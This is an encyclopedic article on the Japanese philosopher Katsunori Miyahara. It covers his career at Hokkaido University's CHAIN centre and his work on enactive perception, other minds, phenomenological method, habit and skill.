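# Katsunori Miyahara, philosopher of embodied and enactive cognition

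## Education, posts and present role

Katsunori Miyahara (宮原克典) is a Japanese philosopher who works on cognitive science, phenomenology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at Hokkaido University in Sapporo, at the Center for Human Nature, Artificial Intelligence, and Neuroscience (CHAIN). People are living creatures who get by through bodily interaction with their surroundings, and much of his writing is about what this implies for perception and thought. On researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, he describes this work as embodied cognition and lists skill, habit, pain, consciousness and empathy as recent topics. Among phenomenologists he draws most on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and he sometimes compares Japanese and Western thinkers.

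### The basic vocabulary

Phenomenology, the philosophical tradition begun by Edmund Husserl, studies experience through careful reflection on how things appear to the person having it. Someone looking at a coffee cup, for instance, sees only the near side but takes it to be a whole cup with a back. A phenomenologist wants to describe that experience properly before asking what the brain is doing. In *Neuroscience and phenomenology*, a talk at the Japanese brain-research centre CiNet, Miyahara (2024) went through several attempts since the 1990s to bring phenomenology and natural science together, though many people think of the tradition as hostile to science.

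Representationalism is the view that the mind works by forming inner states that stand for things in the world. In his doctoral thesis, *エナクションの現象学* ("The Phenomenology of Enaction"), Miyahara explains the idea with the sentence "Pochi is a Chihuahua", which has physical features, such as the black ink on the page, and also a meaning. A mental representation would likewise be something physical with a meaning. Representationalists have usually added that thinking consists of transforming these states by rules that depend only on their form, and that all of it happens inside the head. On this view, reaching for a coffee cup begins with an inner model of the cup's shape, size and position, from which the brain computes a movement.

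Embodied cognition is a family of views that thinking and perceiving depend on the body's activity in its surroundings, not only on the brain. Proponents disagree about what the body contributes. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson hold that human physiology shapes our concepts and reasoning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that behave intelligently in a suitable environment without any inner model of it. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that computation takes place in the head, but argues that everyday problem-solving also relies on the body and on things outside it. In the case of the cup, the explanation would include the arm and the table as well as the brain.

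Miyahara starts from enactivism, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They hold that cognition is a living being's activity of making its surroundings meaningful through bodily action. Their argument starts with the single cell. A cell is autonomous because its own activity produces and maintains the organisation it follows, whereas a designer supplies the organisation of a digital computer. To stay alive, a cell has to let in certain ions, such as sodium and calcium, and its membrane reacts to these and not to everything else in the chemical mixture outside. The cell has no separate ion detector, but part of the mixture matters to it and the rest does not. This is the simplest case of what Varela and colleagues call enaction, and they think that animals and people do something similar by perceiving and moving.

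The coffee cup example is also Miyahara's. In his thesis, he points out that nobody checks the cup's shape, size and position one after another before reaching for it, because the look of the cup already guides the hand. The example illustrates the idea more than it proves it, since a representationalist can agree that nobody checks consciously and reply that the brain does the checking unnoticed. Varela and colleagues accept that people can also represent the world objectively, as scientists do, but they think this ability grows out of perceiving and moving. Miyahara's doctoral project came from his complaint that earlier enactivists had never made clear enough what enaction is, or why anyone should prefer the idea.

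### From Tokyo to Sapporo

Miyahara began doctoral study in 2008 and spent seven and a half years on his thesis research. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, the country's main public funder of academic research, funded him through its grants for research fellows in the fiscal years 2008–10 and 2013–15. It also supported him from January 2010 to January 2011 through a separate scheme that sends young researchers overseas. He held a Danish government scholarship from September 2011 to March 2012, and in March he spoke at the Danish philosophical society's annual meeting at Roskilde University. He also received two smaller grants in fiscal 2011, from the Philosophy of Science Society, Japan, and from a University of Tokyo programme for young researchers opening up new fields.

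The University of Tokyo awarded Miyahara a doctorate on 26 November 2015, through the Department of Multi-Disciplinary Sciences in its Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. The university's catalogue entry for the thesis, Miyahara (2015), lists five examiners: Kohji Ishihara (chair), Yukihiro Nobuhara and Yoshiyuki Hirono of the University of Tokyo, Junichi Murata of Rissho University, and Tetsuya Kono of Rikkyo University. The thesis treats seeing things and seeing other people as forms of bodily action.

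Miyahara then held two postdoctoral fellowships abroad, at Harvard University from 2016 to 2018 and at the University of Wollongong in Australia from 2018 to 2020, according to the biography accompanying his March 2026 talk, *Artificial agency and the requirement of individuality*. For the same four years, his entry in the Japanese research-grants database run by the National Institute of Informatics (NII), *Miyahara Katsunori*, lists a research post at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. The two records are compatible if he kept a Japanese affiliation while working overseas.

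In 2020 Miyahara moved to CHAIN as a specially appointed lecturer. Japanese universities commonly use "specially appointed" (*tokunin*) for fixed-term posts. He still had that title on 26 January 2024, when he spoke at CiNet. By 26 September he had become an associate professor, without the prefix, according to a notice from CHAIN (2024) about a conference report he had written with the graduate student Hayate Shimizu. CHAIN became a permanent part of Hokkaido University in 2024. The neuroscientist Masatoshi Yoshida also lost the prefix, going from specially appointed associate professor in March 2023 to full professor by late 2024.

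CHAIN (2025), in a notice of 11 November, and the biography of March 2026 both give Miyahara's title as associate professor. Two directories still list his older title: researchmap has specially appointed lecturer, and PhilPeople, an international directory of philosophers, has lecturer.

His grants since the move follow the themes of his writing. As principal investigator, he has held one on habit (2020–22) and one on enactive accounts of knowledge and reality (2023–25). A third, in a larger funding category, runs from 2026 to 2029 and supports work on an enactive approach to the narrative self, the self as shaped by the stories a person tells about their own life. He has also received Toyota Foundation funding, for April 2022 to March 2025, to work out how people and artificial agents ought to live together.

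### CHAIN

CHAIN grew out of a plan for a degree programme. In March 2017 Hokkaido University's graduate school of letters began preparing a bid for a national scheme to reform graduate education, and its staff chose to combine humanities, brain science and AI. The university then decided that such a programme needed a centre to run it. CHAIN opened in July 2019 with 23 academics on loan from nine parts of the university, according to its self-evaluation for 2022, *2022年度自己点検評価報告書* (2023). Its first three specially appointed staff, one of them a lecturer, arrived between January and April 2020. Hokkaido University's *HU Magazine Litterae Populi Spring 2021* (2021) described CHAIN as Japan's only research centre specialising in this combination of fields, though its director, the phenomenologist Shigeru Taguchi, says only that such centres are uncommon.

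Master's and doctoral students from anywhere in Hokkaido University can apply to CHAIN's programme, which they take on top of their normal degree. There are 20 places a year, though 27 students joined in 2022, bringing the total to 60. The centre's own courses that year included a deep-learning practical, introductions to the philosophy of mind and to the science of consciousness, and a class called "Philosophy and ethics of artificial minds". According to CHAIN's website, students must also attend a summer and a winter school every year and do practical work outside the classroom, such as an internship at a company or a research stay elsewhere. The five-day winter school in February 2023 covered the simplest forms of cognition and agency. One of its two visiting lecturers, Nick Brancazio, came from Wollongong.

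Research at the centre has four themes: consciousness, the self, sociality and rationality. In a 2024 Hokkaido University interview, *Producing new knowledge through the intersection of disciplines*, Taguchi described how the disciplines work together. He works with Yoshida on enactivism and its bearing on consciousness and communication, and with the mathematician Hayato Saigo on expressing philosophical ideas about time and living things mathematically. He also talks of using AI as a mirror for understanding people, and gives the example of a study by the company Araya in which software agents explored a virtual environment. Agents with a built-in equivalent of boredom stopped repeating themselves and explored more efficiently, which leads him to speculate that boredom helped early humans to survive. The study shows that such a mechanism can be useful, but not that human evolution relied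 on it.

Engineers also use ideas from philosophy. Some phenomenologists hold that we understand other people by superposing ourselves and them. Taguchi reports that an AI system with a mechanism of this kind learned to work out how the world looks from another's position, using only data from its own.

It is harder to judge how much of CHAIN's output crosses disciplines. Many of the papers in the 2022 self-evaluation belong to a single field, such as formal logic, the structure of blood proteins or the eye movements of marmosets. Miyahara's work mixes disciplines more. Yoshida had a small share of the habit grant. In 2022 Miyahara published a commentary with the philosopher Kengo Miyazono and with Keisuke Suzuki, who studies artificial life and the bodily sense of self. In 2025 he co-authored an experimental paper with Suzuki, Yusuke Haruki and the cognitive neuroscientist Kenji Ogawa on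 smartphones and people's awareness of their own bodies. All four co-authors have belonged to CHAIN, Haruki as a student on its programme.

### Translation and collaborators

As a doctoral student, Miyahara helped translate *The Phenomenological Mind* by Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi into Japanese. According to the University of Wollongong's *Major publications*, the English original came out in 2008 and the Japanese version in 2011. The publisher presented the book as the first proper introduction to basic questions about the mind from a phenomenological point of view. It covers the standard topics of a philosophy of mind course, such as perception, action, self-consciousness and knowledge of other minds, and tests phenomenological ideas against scientific cases. These include phantom limbs, disorders of the self in schizophrenia, and blindsight, in which people respond to things they report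 not seeing. Miyahara's thesis has much the same aim, and its seventh chapter is his own revised Japanese translation of a paper he first published in English.

Gallagher and Miyahara published a chapter together in 2012, "Neo-pragmatism and enactive intentionality", which appears in the Open Commons of Phenomenology's *Shaun Gallagher*. Gallagher has held a chair in philosophy at the University of Memphis since 2011. He has also held a fellowship at Wollongong since 2014, so he had a post there during both of Miyahara's years at the university. He spoke at CHAIN's founding symposium in November 2019, and the centre lists him as an outside research partner.

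Miyahara's most frequent collaborators are in Japan. According to NII's database, he has worked most often with the philosopher Takuya Niikawa, on seven projects and nineteen publications or talks. Niikawa led four of those projects, the first from Chiba University and the latest two from Kobe University. Satoshi Nishida of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, who hosted the CiNet talk, and Hiro Taiyo Hamada are next, with five projects and sixteen publications or talks each. The four have worked together since 2017 on ways of studying conscious experience that combine phenomenology with experiment.

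The ranking is only a rough guide, however. It shows no shared publications with Shogo Tanaka, although the same database entry includes a 2023 article by Miyahara and Tanaka, and the two published another in 2025. Tokai University's *Shogo Tanaka* lists him as a professor in its department of psychological and sociological studies. Tanaka led a project on the embodied self from 2020 to 2023, with Miyahara as a member, and is Miyahara's main collaborator on the narrative self. Seisuke Hayakawa is his main collaborator on empathy, and Shimizu on some of the chatbot work.

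### Editorial and society roles

Miyahara is an editor of *Philosophy of AI* and a member of the editorial committee of *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, which has published his papers since 2011. He also sits on the council of the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind. At the society's first annual web conference, in 2023, he and Shimizu gave a talk on whether virtue ethics supports giving moral standing to large language models.

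## Perception, other minds and the study of experience

Miyahara wrote his doctoral thesis against the idea that the mind sits inside the head. He finds two versions of this idea. In the literal version, thinking and perceiving are just things the brain does. In the other, minds are private, so people know their own easily and can only guess at anyone else's. He links both to many problems, including the puzzle of how a brain that anyone can observe gives rise to private experience, the worry that we never know the world itself, and even the feeling that life has no meaning. He admits that dropping the idea might not make these problems go away, and that somebody might solve them without dropping it.

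The thesis is meant only to show that seeing objects and seeing other people are bodily activities. It leaves open whether the mind uses representations. An action-centred view of perception does not settle that question, because some philosophers who believe in representations now think that certain representations serve only to guide action.

### Cells, computers and colours

Like other enactivists, Miyahara starts from living things. Their model of an autonomous system is the cell, which maintains its own organisation. By contrast, the thesis calls a digital computer "heteronomous", meaning that its rules come from outside it.

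A cell also interacts regularly with its surroundings, such as by taking in the ions it needs. Enactivists call this repeated two-way exchange structural coupling. Autonomy and coupling alone do not make something a living thing. An ants' nest has both but lacks a physical boundary like a membrane, so Miyahara finds it hard to say whether the nest counts as one organism.

His 2022 commentary with Suzuki and Miyazono was also about boundaries. It discussed the "Markov blanket", a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings that some theorists use to say where an organism or a mind ends. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, living things actively make their own boundaries, but the theory presupposes a blanket and does not explain how anything produces one.

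Varela and colleagues used colour vision to try to bridge the wide gap between ions and human perception, but Miyahara thinks they failed. They showed that colour vision is useful to animals, for instance because changes of colour give clues about the weather. But knowledge can be useful for action without itself guiding any movement. They also showed that the colours an animal sees depend on its body, but the body part they had in mind was the brain, and someone who puts the mind inside the head will accept that. Miyahara attributes the failure to their doing too little of the careful reflection on experience that they called for.

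### Seeing an object

Enactivism works best where seeing leads directly to action, as in reaching for a cup. Miyahara considers a harder case, in which someone notices a wallet lying in the road and looks at it without intending to pick it up. This kind of seeing leads to thoughts, such as the thought that the wallet is black, and it is not obvious why it should count as an action.

When we look at a tomato, we see a whole tomato, although only its front is in view. The American philosopher Alva Noë had already proposed that this is because we know, in a practical way, how the view would change if we moved. For example, we know that leaning to the right would reveal more red skin. Similarly, he says that a round plate at an angle looks elliptical, but we see it as round because we grasp how the ellipse would change as we moved.

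Miyahara doubts that we normally see the ellipse at all. To see it, people have to adjust their focus, follow the outline with their eyes or frame the plate with their hands, and while they do so they lose sight of the round plate. He also argues that the movements come too late to test guesses about the object, since people turn a tomato round to check for blemishes after they have seen that it is a tomato. In later papers, Noë wrote that perceiving does not require movement, only an understanding of what movement would do. Miyahara concludes that Noë's theory again makes perception a process inside the head, in which we apply knowledge to appearances.

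He prefers an account of perception based on Merleau-Ponty, and first published on the topic in *In What Sense Is Perception Active?* (2010). In one example, a wallet first appears as a vague shape at the edge of view, which might be a bit of rubbish. It attracts the person's attention, their eyes and head turn, perhaps they step closer, and then they clearly see a wallet. They don't have to plan these movements. When things look too far away or too close, they feel a slight discomfort that the body moves to relieve. His best example is a friend who shows off a new wallet by holding it right in front of your face. You want to pull your head back, and it is unpleasant not to. On this account, the skill involved in seeing moves the body until things look clear, and the object guides the movement as much as the person does.

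This is a convincing description of noticing something in the street. It is less clear that the movements are part of seeing rather than a way of putting the eyes in a good position to see, since people can often recognise a picture that appears too briefly for their eyes to move.

Miyahara addresses a version of this worry using tests from the philosopher Robert Rupert, who thinks that anyone who redraws the boundaries of the mind needs independent reasons for doing so and should be able to help science progress. Miyahara draws his reasons from ordinary life, where there are rules against staring and people learn techniques for tasting wine or spotting birds, much as they do for other actions. The rules against staring give him little support, since they govern where people look, and nobody disputes that looking is an action.

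As a scientific example, Miyahara cites a 1955 experiment by James and Eleanor Gibson. Thirty-two adults and children looked at a scribbled spiral, then tried to pick out exact copies from 33 cards, repeating the task until they made no mistakes. Seven of the older children also described the cards aloud, and their descriptions became more specific as they improved. The Gibsons concluded that perceptual learning means responding to more of what is there rather than interpreting the same sensations better. Miyahara admits that someone who locates perception inside the head could explain the same data. He needs the experiment only to show that treating perception as an activity leads to useful research, and it does.

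### Patients who can see but not reach

Optic ataxia is a more direct threat to the idea that seeing is a kind of visually guided action. It follows damage to the rear part of the parietal cortex, and people who have it struggle to reach for things they can see. The French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's group studied a woman with the condition who judged the size of objects accurately but made errors when she tried to grasp them. If seeing is a kind of visually guided action, it is odd that she could still see size accurately when her grasping was impaired.

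In the reverse case, a patient known as DF could not recognise shapes by sight but could post a card through a slot. From cases like these, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale concluded that the brain has one visual system for action and another for conscious perception. Miyahara thinks DF's case does not conflict with his view, because he claims that seeing involves visually guided movement, not that such movement is enough for seeing. Optic ataxia could conflict with it, but he replies that researchers usually test hand movements, whereas the movements that matter for seeing are those of the eyes and head. He says optic ataxia would be a counterexample if patients had lost those movements as well and could still see.

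The thesis has the merit of specifying what would refute it, but the evidence Miyahara found points away from refutation. In a study of ten patients, nine grasped the target every time after looking at it as instructed, so they could evidently still aim their eyes. Miyahara also expected patients to see slightly abnormally, because the damaged area probably plays some part in eye movements. Another study tested whether a patient, IG, could spot changes between two objects. In central vision, IG scored above 90%, as healthy people did. In peripheral vision, IG still caught every change of shape but scored below 80% for size, below 70% for orientation and below 60% for position.

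One patient provides limited evidence, and a problem with attention might produce the same pattern. The studies support Miyahara's claim that optic ataxia has not refuted his view, but they do not show that eye movements are part of seeing.

### Does seeing require concepts?

The philosopher John McDowell holds that perception draws on the same conceptual abilities as thought. He argues that seeing a wallet can justify the belief that there is a wallet there. A bare sensation might cause the belief, but McDowell thinks that only something with conceptual content can be a reason for it. The phenomenologist Hubert Dreyfus replied that perception relies on bodily skills that don't need concepts. When people open a door, for example, they shape their hands to fit the doorknob without thinking about it.

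In two 2009 papers, Miyahara argued that McDowell's view and the phenomenological one could not both be right. In his thesis, he argues that they can. If bodily skill first made a wallet clear and concepts arrived afterwards, people would see things without concepts, which McDowell rules out. If concepts came first, movements would only select from a finished picture, whereas Miyahara thinks they change how things look. He resolves this by arguing that moving in order to see clearly is itself a way of using concepts.

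Miyahara first argues that thinking can involve the body. Someone who works out on paper what a $32 book costs at 117 yen to the dollar is still thinking while writing down the digits. He then argues that the parts of a conceptual process need not be conceptual themselves, since thought consists of the activity of neurons and no neuron uses concepts. So each small movement of the eyes can be nonconceptual, as Dreyfus holds, even if seeing as a whole is conceptual, as McDowell holds.

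This removes the contradiction, but the result is weaker than it sounds because, unlike arithmetic on paper, turning one's eyes towards a shape in the road is not obviously conceptual. Dogs and babies do it too, and philosophers who deny that perception requires concepts appeal to such cases. Miyahara would need to say what makes the same movements conceptual in an adult.

### Seeing that someone is sad

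The second half of the thesis is about people. There are three main accounts of how an onlooker knows that a child is sad when she has tears in her eyes, a turned-down mouth and trembling lips.

According to the "theory theory", the onlooker infers the child's sadness from general knowledge of how sad people look and behave. This account has the advantage of also covering things nobody can see, such as why she is sad. Simulation theorists say that the onlooker imagines being in the child's place. The onlooker might first imagine being angry, but anger would make them want to scream and the child is not screaming, so they try sadness, which fits better. This account is appealingly economical, because a person's own mind already works like other minds and nobody has to learn a theory of how minds work. Supporters of direct perception, such as Gallagher and Zahavi, say that the onlooker can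 simply see the sadness in her face, which is certainly how it seems in simple cases.

Miyahara rejects the obvious reply that we infer or simulate others' mental states without noticing. He argues that inference produces beliefs, and that our perception of others does not behave like belief. Film audiences know that an actor is not really sad, but the actor still looks sad to them, just as the two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. He later advises people to step back from what they directly perceive in a chatbot, which is a similar case.

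This argument does not defeat every theory of hidden inference. The philosopher Joel Smith builds on Husserl, who thought that to see a person is to see a body and take it to belong to someone who has experiences. Those experiences never come into view, unlike the back of a die, which you can see by turning it round, but you can check the person's behaviour. You might expect a sad child to burst into tears, or to cheer up when her mother arrives, and you go on seeing a sad child as long as such expectations are met. Smith suggests that unconscious knowledge of psychology produces these expectations.

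Miyahara objects that this is no longer inference in the usual sense, since it produces expectations rather than beliefs. He adds that brain studies have found different areas active when people reason about minds and when they perceive other people. But he is willing to accept that psychological knowledge plays a part, which seems a large concession. Someone who thinks the mind is in the head could agree with him about what the experience is like and still say that the brain works out the sadness from the face.

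He treats simulation in a similar way. Mirror neurons are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. Miyahara proposes that the mirror system helps us predict what another person will do next, which helps us respond, although its activity looks like evidence that we simulate people unconsciously.

### Interaction and touch

Responding matters because, in Miyahara's view, much of our perception of others happens while we interact with them. When a friend at dinner points to the right, you look, see the soy sauce and pass it. You do this without forming a judgement about your friend's state of mind, but it isn't a reflex either. Miyahara contrasts it with a Japanese game in which you must avoid turning your head the way the other player points. When you lose, it feels as if the finger pulled your head round, but passing the soy sauce feels nothing like that.

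Interaction can also change how people understand a situation. For example, someone on a video call who gets no reaction because of a bad connection might become uneasy and repeat the point more mildly. The enactivists Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making, and they claim that even a detached observer interacts with the other person to some minimal degree. Miyahara argues that this claim can apply only to perceiving someone who is present, because readers understand characters in novels without any interaction. Even when the person is present, it is not obvious what the interaction would be, since you may clench your fists while watching an exhausted climber but not while watching passers-by from a café.

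His own defence of the idea depends on touch. Expectations about behaviour may explain how we see what someone feels, but not how we come to see a body as somebody's in the first place. Husserl thought we notice a likeness between that body and our own, but we feel our own body from within and see other bodies from outside, so there is little likeness to notice. Following Merleau-Ponty, Miyahara argues that we first become aware of another subject when someone touches us. He uses this to explain why enactivists treat interacting with people as more basic than observing them. Any such argument has to distinguish a person's touch from the brush of a branch, which we experience just as passively.

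Two English-language papers address related topics. The 2011 paper assumes that we perceive other people's minds and asks what follows for intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about things. It proposes a compromise between enactivists, who say that what we perceive depends on what we do or could do, and supporters of the "extended mind" such as Andy Clark, who emphasise the body but reject this claim. According to PhilPeople, it starts from views that extended-mind supporters already accept, including that non-human minds exist.

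Miyahara's 2015 paper with Nivedita Gangopadhyay examined theories of perception that no longer treat access to other minds as the central question. The thesis cites it for the qualification that a child's sadness is not a property of her face in the way that redness is a property of an apple. Her face expresses the sadness, but something about it remains inaccessible. Miyahara's later account of empathy gives more weight to listening.

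### Phenomenology in the laboratory

Miyahara has also used phenomenology to criticise integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness. The theory starts from "axioms", supposedly self-evident features of every experience, and derives from them what a physical system must be like to be conscious. Its integration axiom holds that each experience is a unified whole. In a 2019 paper listed on PhilPeople, Miyahara draws on Merleau-Ponty and the phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch to argue that this axiom is ambiguous. The title separates the content of an experience from the subject's attitude, and talk of unity could blur the two. For example, the colour and shape of a wallet are unified in a different way from the wallet and a person's interest in it. This ambiguity is a serious problem because the rest of the theory rests on the axioms, though its supporters could still choose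 one reading and defend it.

Arguments like this depend on people describing their experience well, and Miyahara has worked with Niikawa, Hamada and Nishida on how to improve these descriptions. *Developing a Short-term Phenomenological Training Program* (Miyahara, Niikawa and colleagues, 2020) reports lessons from their attempts to train people quickly. In the same year, Niikawa, Miyahara and colleagues proposed a "contrast-based" method for studying features of experience that are hard to pin down, such as its structure in space and time. They applied it to binocular rivalry, which happens when each eye receives a different picture. People usually see first one and then the other, so their experience changes while the pictures stay the same.

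The group's brain-imaging study deals with the first step of the phenomenological method. People normally attend to the things around them, and a phenomenologist tries to suspend this habit and attend to the experience itself. In his 2023 grant report, Miyahara wrote that the team had promising brain data but had not published it, because the pandemic had delayed the experiments. Nishida, Hamada and colleagues presented a poster, *Neural mechanisms underlying phenomenological attitude toward conscious experience*, in August 2023, and a preprint followed in July 2024.

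In the preprint *Neural correlates of phenomenological attitude toward perceptual experience*, Nishida, Hamada and colleagues asked participants to choose which of two sentences better captured their experience. Some sentences directed attention to the outside world and others to the experience of it. Participants took longer over the second kind but made fewer errors, which suggests that this task was not simply harder. The researchers could tell which task someone was doing from patterns of activity in several brain areas involved in movement, including the premotor cortex and the cerebellum. These areas were less active when people attended to their experience. Nishida and colleagues infer that this phenomenological attitude suppresses information related to action.

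That fits the thesis well. If ordinary seeing prepares the body to move, stepping back from it should reduce activity in the brain areas that control movement. But the two tasks also used different sentences, and reading about a thing may engage those areas more than reading about an experience does. The difference between the tasks does not by itself show that choosing between sentences made people suspend their habits in the way Husserl meant.

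## Habit, skill, selfhood and empathy

People who drive to work every morning can do it while thinking about something else. They don't deliberate about when to brake or change lanes, yet they arrive safely even though the traffic differs from day to day. In *The Pragmatic Intelligence of Habits* (2021), Miyahara and Ian Robertson ask how habitual acts can seem close to automatic and still often suit the situation. If nobody is controlling a response, it is hard to see how it could suit the situation except by luck.

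Miyahara and Robertson call behaviour intelligent when it fits the circumstances and serves some standard, such as a personal goal, a social norm or a biological need, even if it involves no reasoning. Some philosophers define intelligence more strictly, in terms of concepts and logical inference. Under that definition, the driver's habits could be intelligent only if they contained some hidden thinking.

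### Reflexes or beliefs

Gilbert Ryle, the British philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Mind*, would have called the driving a skill and not a habit, because he thought a habit yields the same response every time, while a skilled performance varies with the circumstances. Many scientists think of habits similarly. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, report that researchers almost universally treat a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response that becomes obligatory through repetition. Huffermann, who cites Miyahara's papers among the criticisms of this view, gives the usual definition, which is that recurring cues trigger habits and that habits do not respond to short-term changes in a person's goals. This definition fits people who check Facebook during a conversation they care about.

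Miyahara and Robertson answer with Ryle's own example, smoking. Besides lighting up, habitual smokers want cigarettes, think about them and do whatever the situation requires to get one. This reply is weaker than it looks, since a smoker who drives to an all-night shop is probably planning, and Ryle could say that the habit produces only the craving.

Their other examples are more convincing. People who habitually favour insiders can be fully aware of doing so. Studies have found that people can hold back a habitual response by watching out for it, so habits are not always mindless. Many animals also adapt flexibly to their surroundings without the care and self-criticism that Ryle expected of intelligent action. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, also finds Ryle's distinction between skill and habit problematic, and thinks that Ryle's more important argument, that practical skill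 does not depend on knowing truths, does not need that distinction.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Du and colleagues point out that researchers use "habit" for many kinds of behaviour. Someone who studies slips, in which people pick the wrong action in response to a cue, could accept everything Miyahara says about driving but call it skill rather than habit. Miyahara and Robertson think the boundary between habit and skill is blurred, but they leave drawing it for another occasion.

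The American philosopher Jason Stanley takes the opposite view and treats habits as a kind of belief. On his account, an American driver pulls out into the right-hand lane because she believes this is a safe way to join the road. She gives this belief a probability of 1, so she acts on it at once and doesn't reconsider it when the evidence changes. If she moves to Britain and learns that people drive on the left, she has two contradictory beliefs and keeps acting on the old one. Stanley can therefore explain why habits are usually sensible but hard to change.

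Miyahara and Robertson find this consistent but see no good reason to accept it. Stanley calls it the more natural description, but they reply that it is natural only to someone who already thinks intelligence comes from having beliefs. They also argue that beliefs are too general to explain the details of what people do. A driver may believe she should stay two seconds behind the car in front, but she cannot work out from that belief how hard to press the pedal.

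Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer hold that intelligent action needs automatic motor processes as well as knowledge, so Stanley can reply that the motor processes could settle the details. The argument therefore shows that belief is not enough to explain a habit, but it does not show that habits contain no beliefs.

### At the junction

Miyahara and Robertson start their own answer from Hubert Dreyfus's view that habits work by changing how things look. In a lift, you see someone as standing too close and step back without thinking about it. They accept this, but object that the expert in Dreyfus's account feels drawn to only one course of action. Good drivers keep checking the road around them rather than just waiting for the car in front to look too close. Even someone who reaches for a coffee mug out of habit can do so partly because they put it in that spot earlier.

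To improve on Dreyfus, they turn to the American pragmatist John Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). Suppose an experienced commuter is about to turn at a junction when she sees another car approaching from the far side.

Her habits affect what she sees. She sees that she could finish the turn quickly, and also that she could stop and wait. Dewey thought people with more habits see more possibilities, whereas Dreyfus thought expertise narrows them to one. Miyahara and Robertson give the example of getting to know a campus. At first all the paths look alike. Then one becomes the way to your office. Once you also go regularly to the library and the coffee shop, you see where the other paths lead and can guess where other people are heading.

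The driver still has to accelerate or brake, but she doesn't need to weigh the costs and benefits. If she habitually drives cautiously, she brakes at once, even though she knows she could have gone. For Dewey, habits form a network that includes ways of perceiving, thinking and moving, so one habit can determine an action that another leaves undecided.

She also relies on the road. Lanes and signals limit what she has to deal with, and she adjusts to each change as it comes. A yellow light gives her a problem to solve, but traffic lights also let her cross a busy town without constant thought. If the lights lost power, the same good habits might no longer keep her safe.

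Bad habits have a similar explanation. People who cannot see their phone without checking it have a habit that works in isolation from their other habits, and they probably keep the phone within reach, where its notifications catch their attention. Miyahara and Robertson conclude that whether a habit is intelligent depends largely on how people arrange their lives and surroundings, rather than on the nature of habit itself.

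Miyahara and Robertson's argument is weakest on the choice between accelerating and braking. They allow that the cautious driver decides explicitly, and say she does so out of habit. But once deciding and reasoning can be habits too, their view is closer to Stanley's, and it is harder to maintain that habitual acts are uncontrolled. It would also help to know what happens when the same driver has habits of both caution and hurrying.

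The paper belongs to Miyahara's 2020–22 grant project on habit, which received 3.4 million yen for direct costs. In the final report, *Developing a habit-centred paradigm of philosophy and science of mind* (2023), Miyahara describes three tasks: developing a new concept of habit, building a model of the mind around it, and working out what this means for the sciences of the mind. His main result is that a habit produces a type of action in a type of situation, and that acquiring one changes what people perceive and feel as well as what they do.

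The pandemic stopped the planned conferences, so Miyahara worked mostly with one or two members at a time. He counts twelve articles, four book chapters and nine talks. A few of these have no obvious connection with habit, such as an article by Niikawa and others on lab-grown human brain tissue. The project included the work on sport, Noh drama, empathy and selfhood, though Miyahara had not planned the work on selfhood at the start.

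### Waxing cars and blocking punches

In the 1984 film *The Karate Kid*, the teacher Miyagi makes his pupil Daniel wax cars with repeated circular movements, and Daniel does not know that he is practising how to block a punch. In *Wax On, Wax Off!*, Cappuccio, Miyahara and Ilundáin-Agurruza (2020) use the scene to ask whether someone can build a skill by repeating movements without knowing what they are for.

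The philosopher David Papineau had suggested that athletes do best when they deliberately control the whole action, such as a punch, and leave its component movements to habit. Cappuccio and colleagues agree that athletes need both deliberate control and habit, but object to the assumption that only deliberate thought can give an action its purpose. They prefer Merleau-Ponty's idea of "motor intentionality", in which the body aims at a result that the person does not explicitly represent.

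Merleau-Ponty developed the idea partly from the case of Schneider, a patient with a brain injury. Schneider understood requests to make movements but struggled to carry them out. He could still make wallets, which was his habitual work. Leather varies in toughness, and his materials would not always have been in the same place, so he cannot have been repeating one fixed sequence. Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that he worked purposefully without representing his goal.

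The case doesn't support so strong a claim. Schneider understood what people asked of him, so he could presumably think about a wallet. He may instead have lost the ability to turn such thoughts into movements on request. Cappuccio and colleagues also hedge, writing that he was "allegedly" capable of this work.

A different objection comes from research on training. The psychologist Anders Ericsson held that athletes improve through "deliberate practice", in which they concentrate, set precise goals, measure their progress and keep revising their habits. The philosopher Barbara Montero argues that this practice prevents actions from becoming automatic, so expertise cannot consist of habits alone. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that Ericsson also recommends frequent repetition and breaking a task into parts, which are good ways of forming habits. But they disagree with his view that mental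 representations guide athletes in both training and competition.

In their view, waxing makes Daniel so familiar with the movement that he can later discover a new use for it. Explaining the block to him first would do little good, because he could not yet connect the explanation with any bodily skill. They admit that the film makes the change look almost miraculous. A film scene cannot settle whether explaining first would help, but researchers might find out by training two groups in the same movements, telling only one group what the movements were for, and comparing how well each group blocked.

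### Dreyfus and Zeami

Dreyfus went further than Cappuccio and colleagues, holding that experts at their best are completely absorbed in what they are doing and that conceptual thought gets in their way. In *What the situation affords* (2020), Miyahara, Ransom and Gallagher found a different view in Dewey, for whom intelligent habit involves a thoughtful attitude. In a 2021 chapter, Miyahara compared Dreyfus with Zeami Motokiyo (1363–1443), the actor and playwright who established Noh with his father, Kan'ami. Noh is highly stylised theatre in which actors dance and sing to a fixed choreography.

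Zeami told actors never to forget *shoshin*, the "beginner's mind". He thought people become beginners again at each stage of life, including old age. Miyahara broadly agrees with Dreyfus about skill, but he uses Zeami's idea to argue that Dreyfus takes a healthy, vigorous body for granted. An elderly actor cannot simply keep doing what worked at thirty. Miyahara concludes that understanding how habit relates to skill requires considering the condition of the body.

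Dreyfus could reply that experts adapt to an ageing body, much as a driver gets used to a heavier car. But while they are adapting, experts may have to think about movements that used to need no thought, and Dreyfus's account leaves little room for experts who do that.

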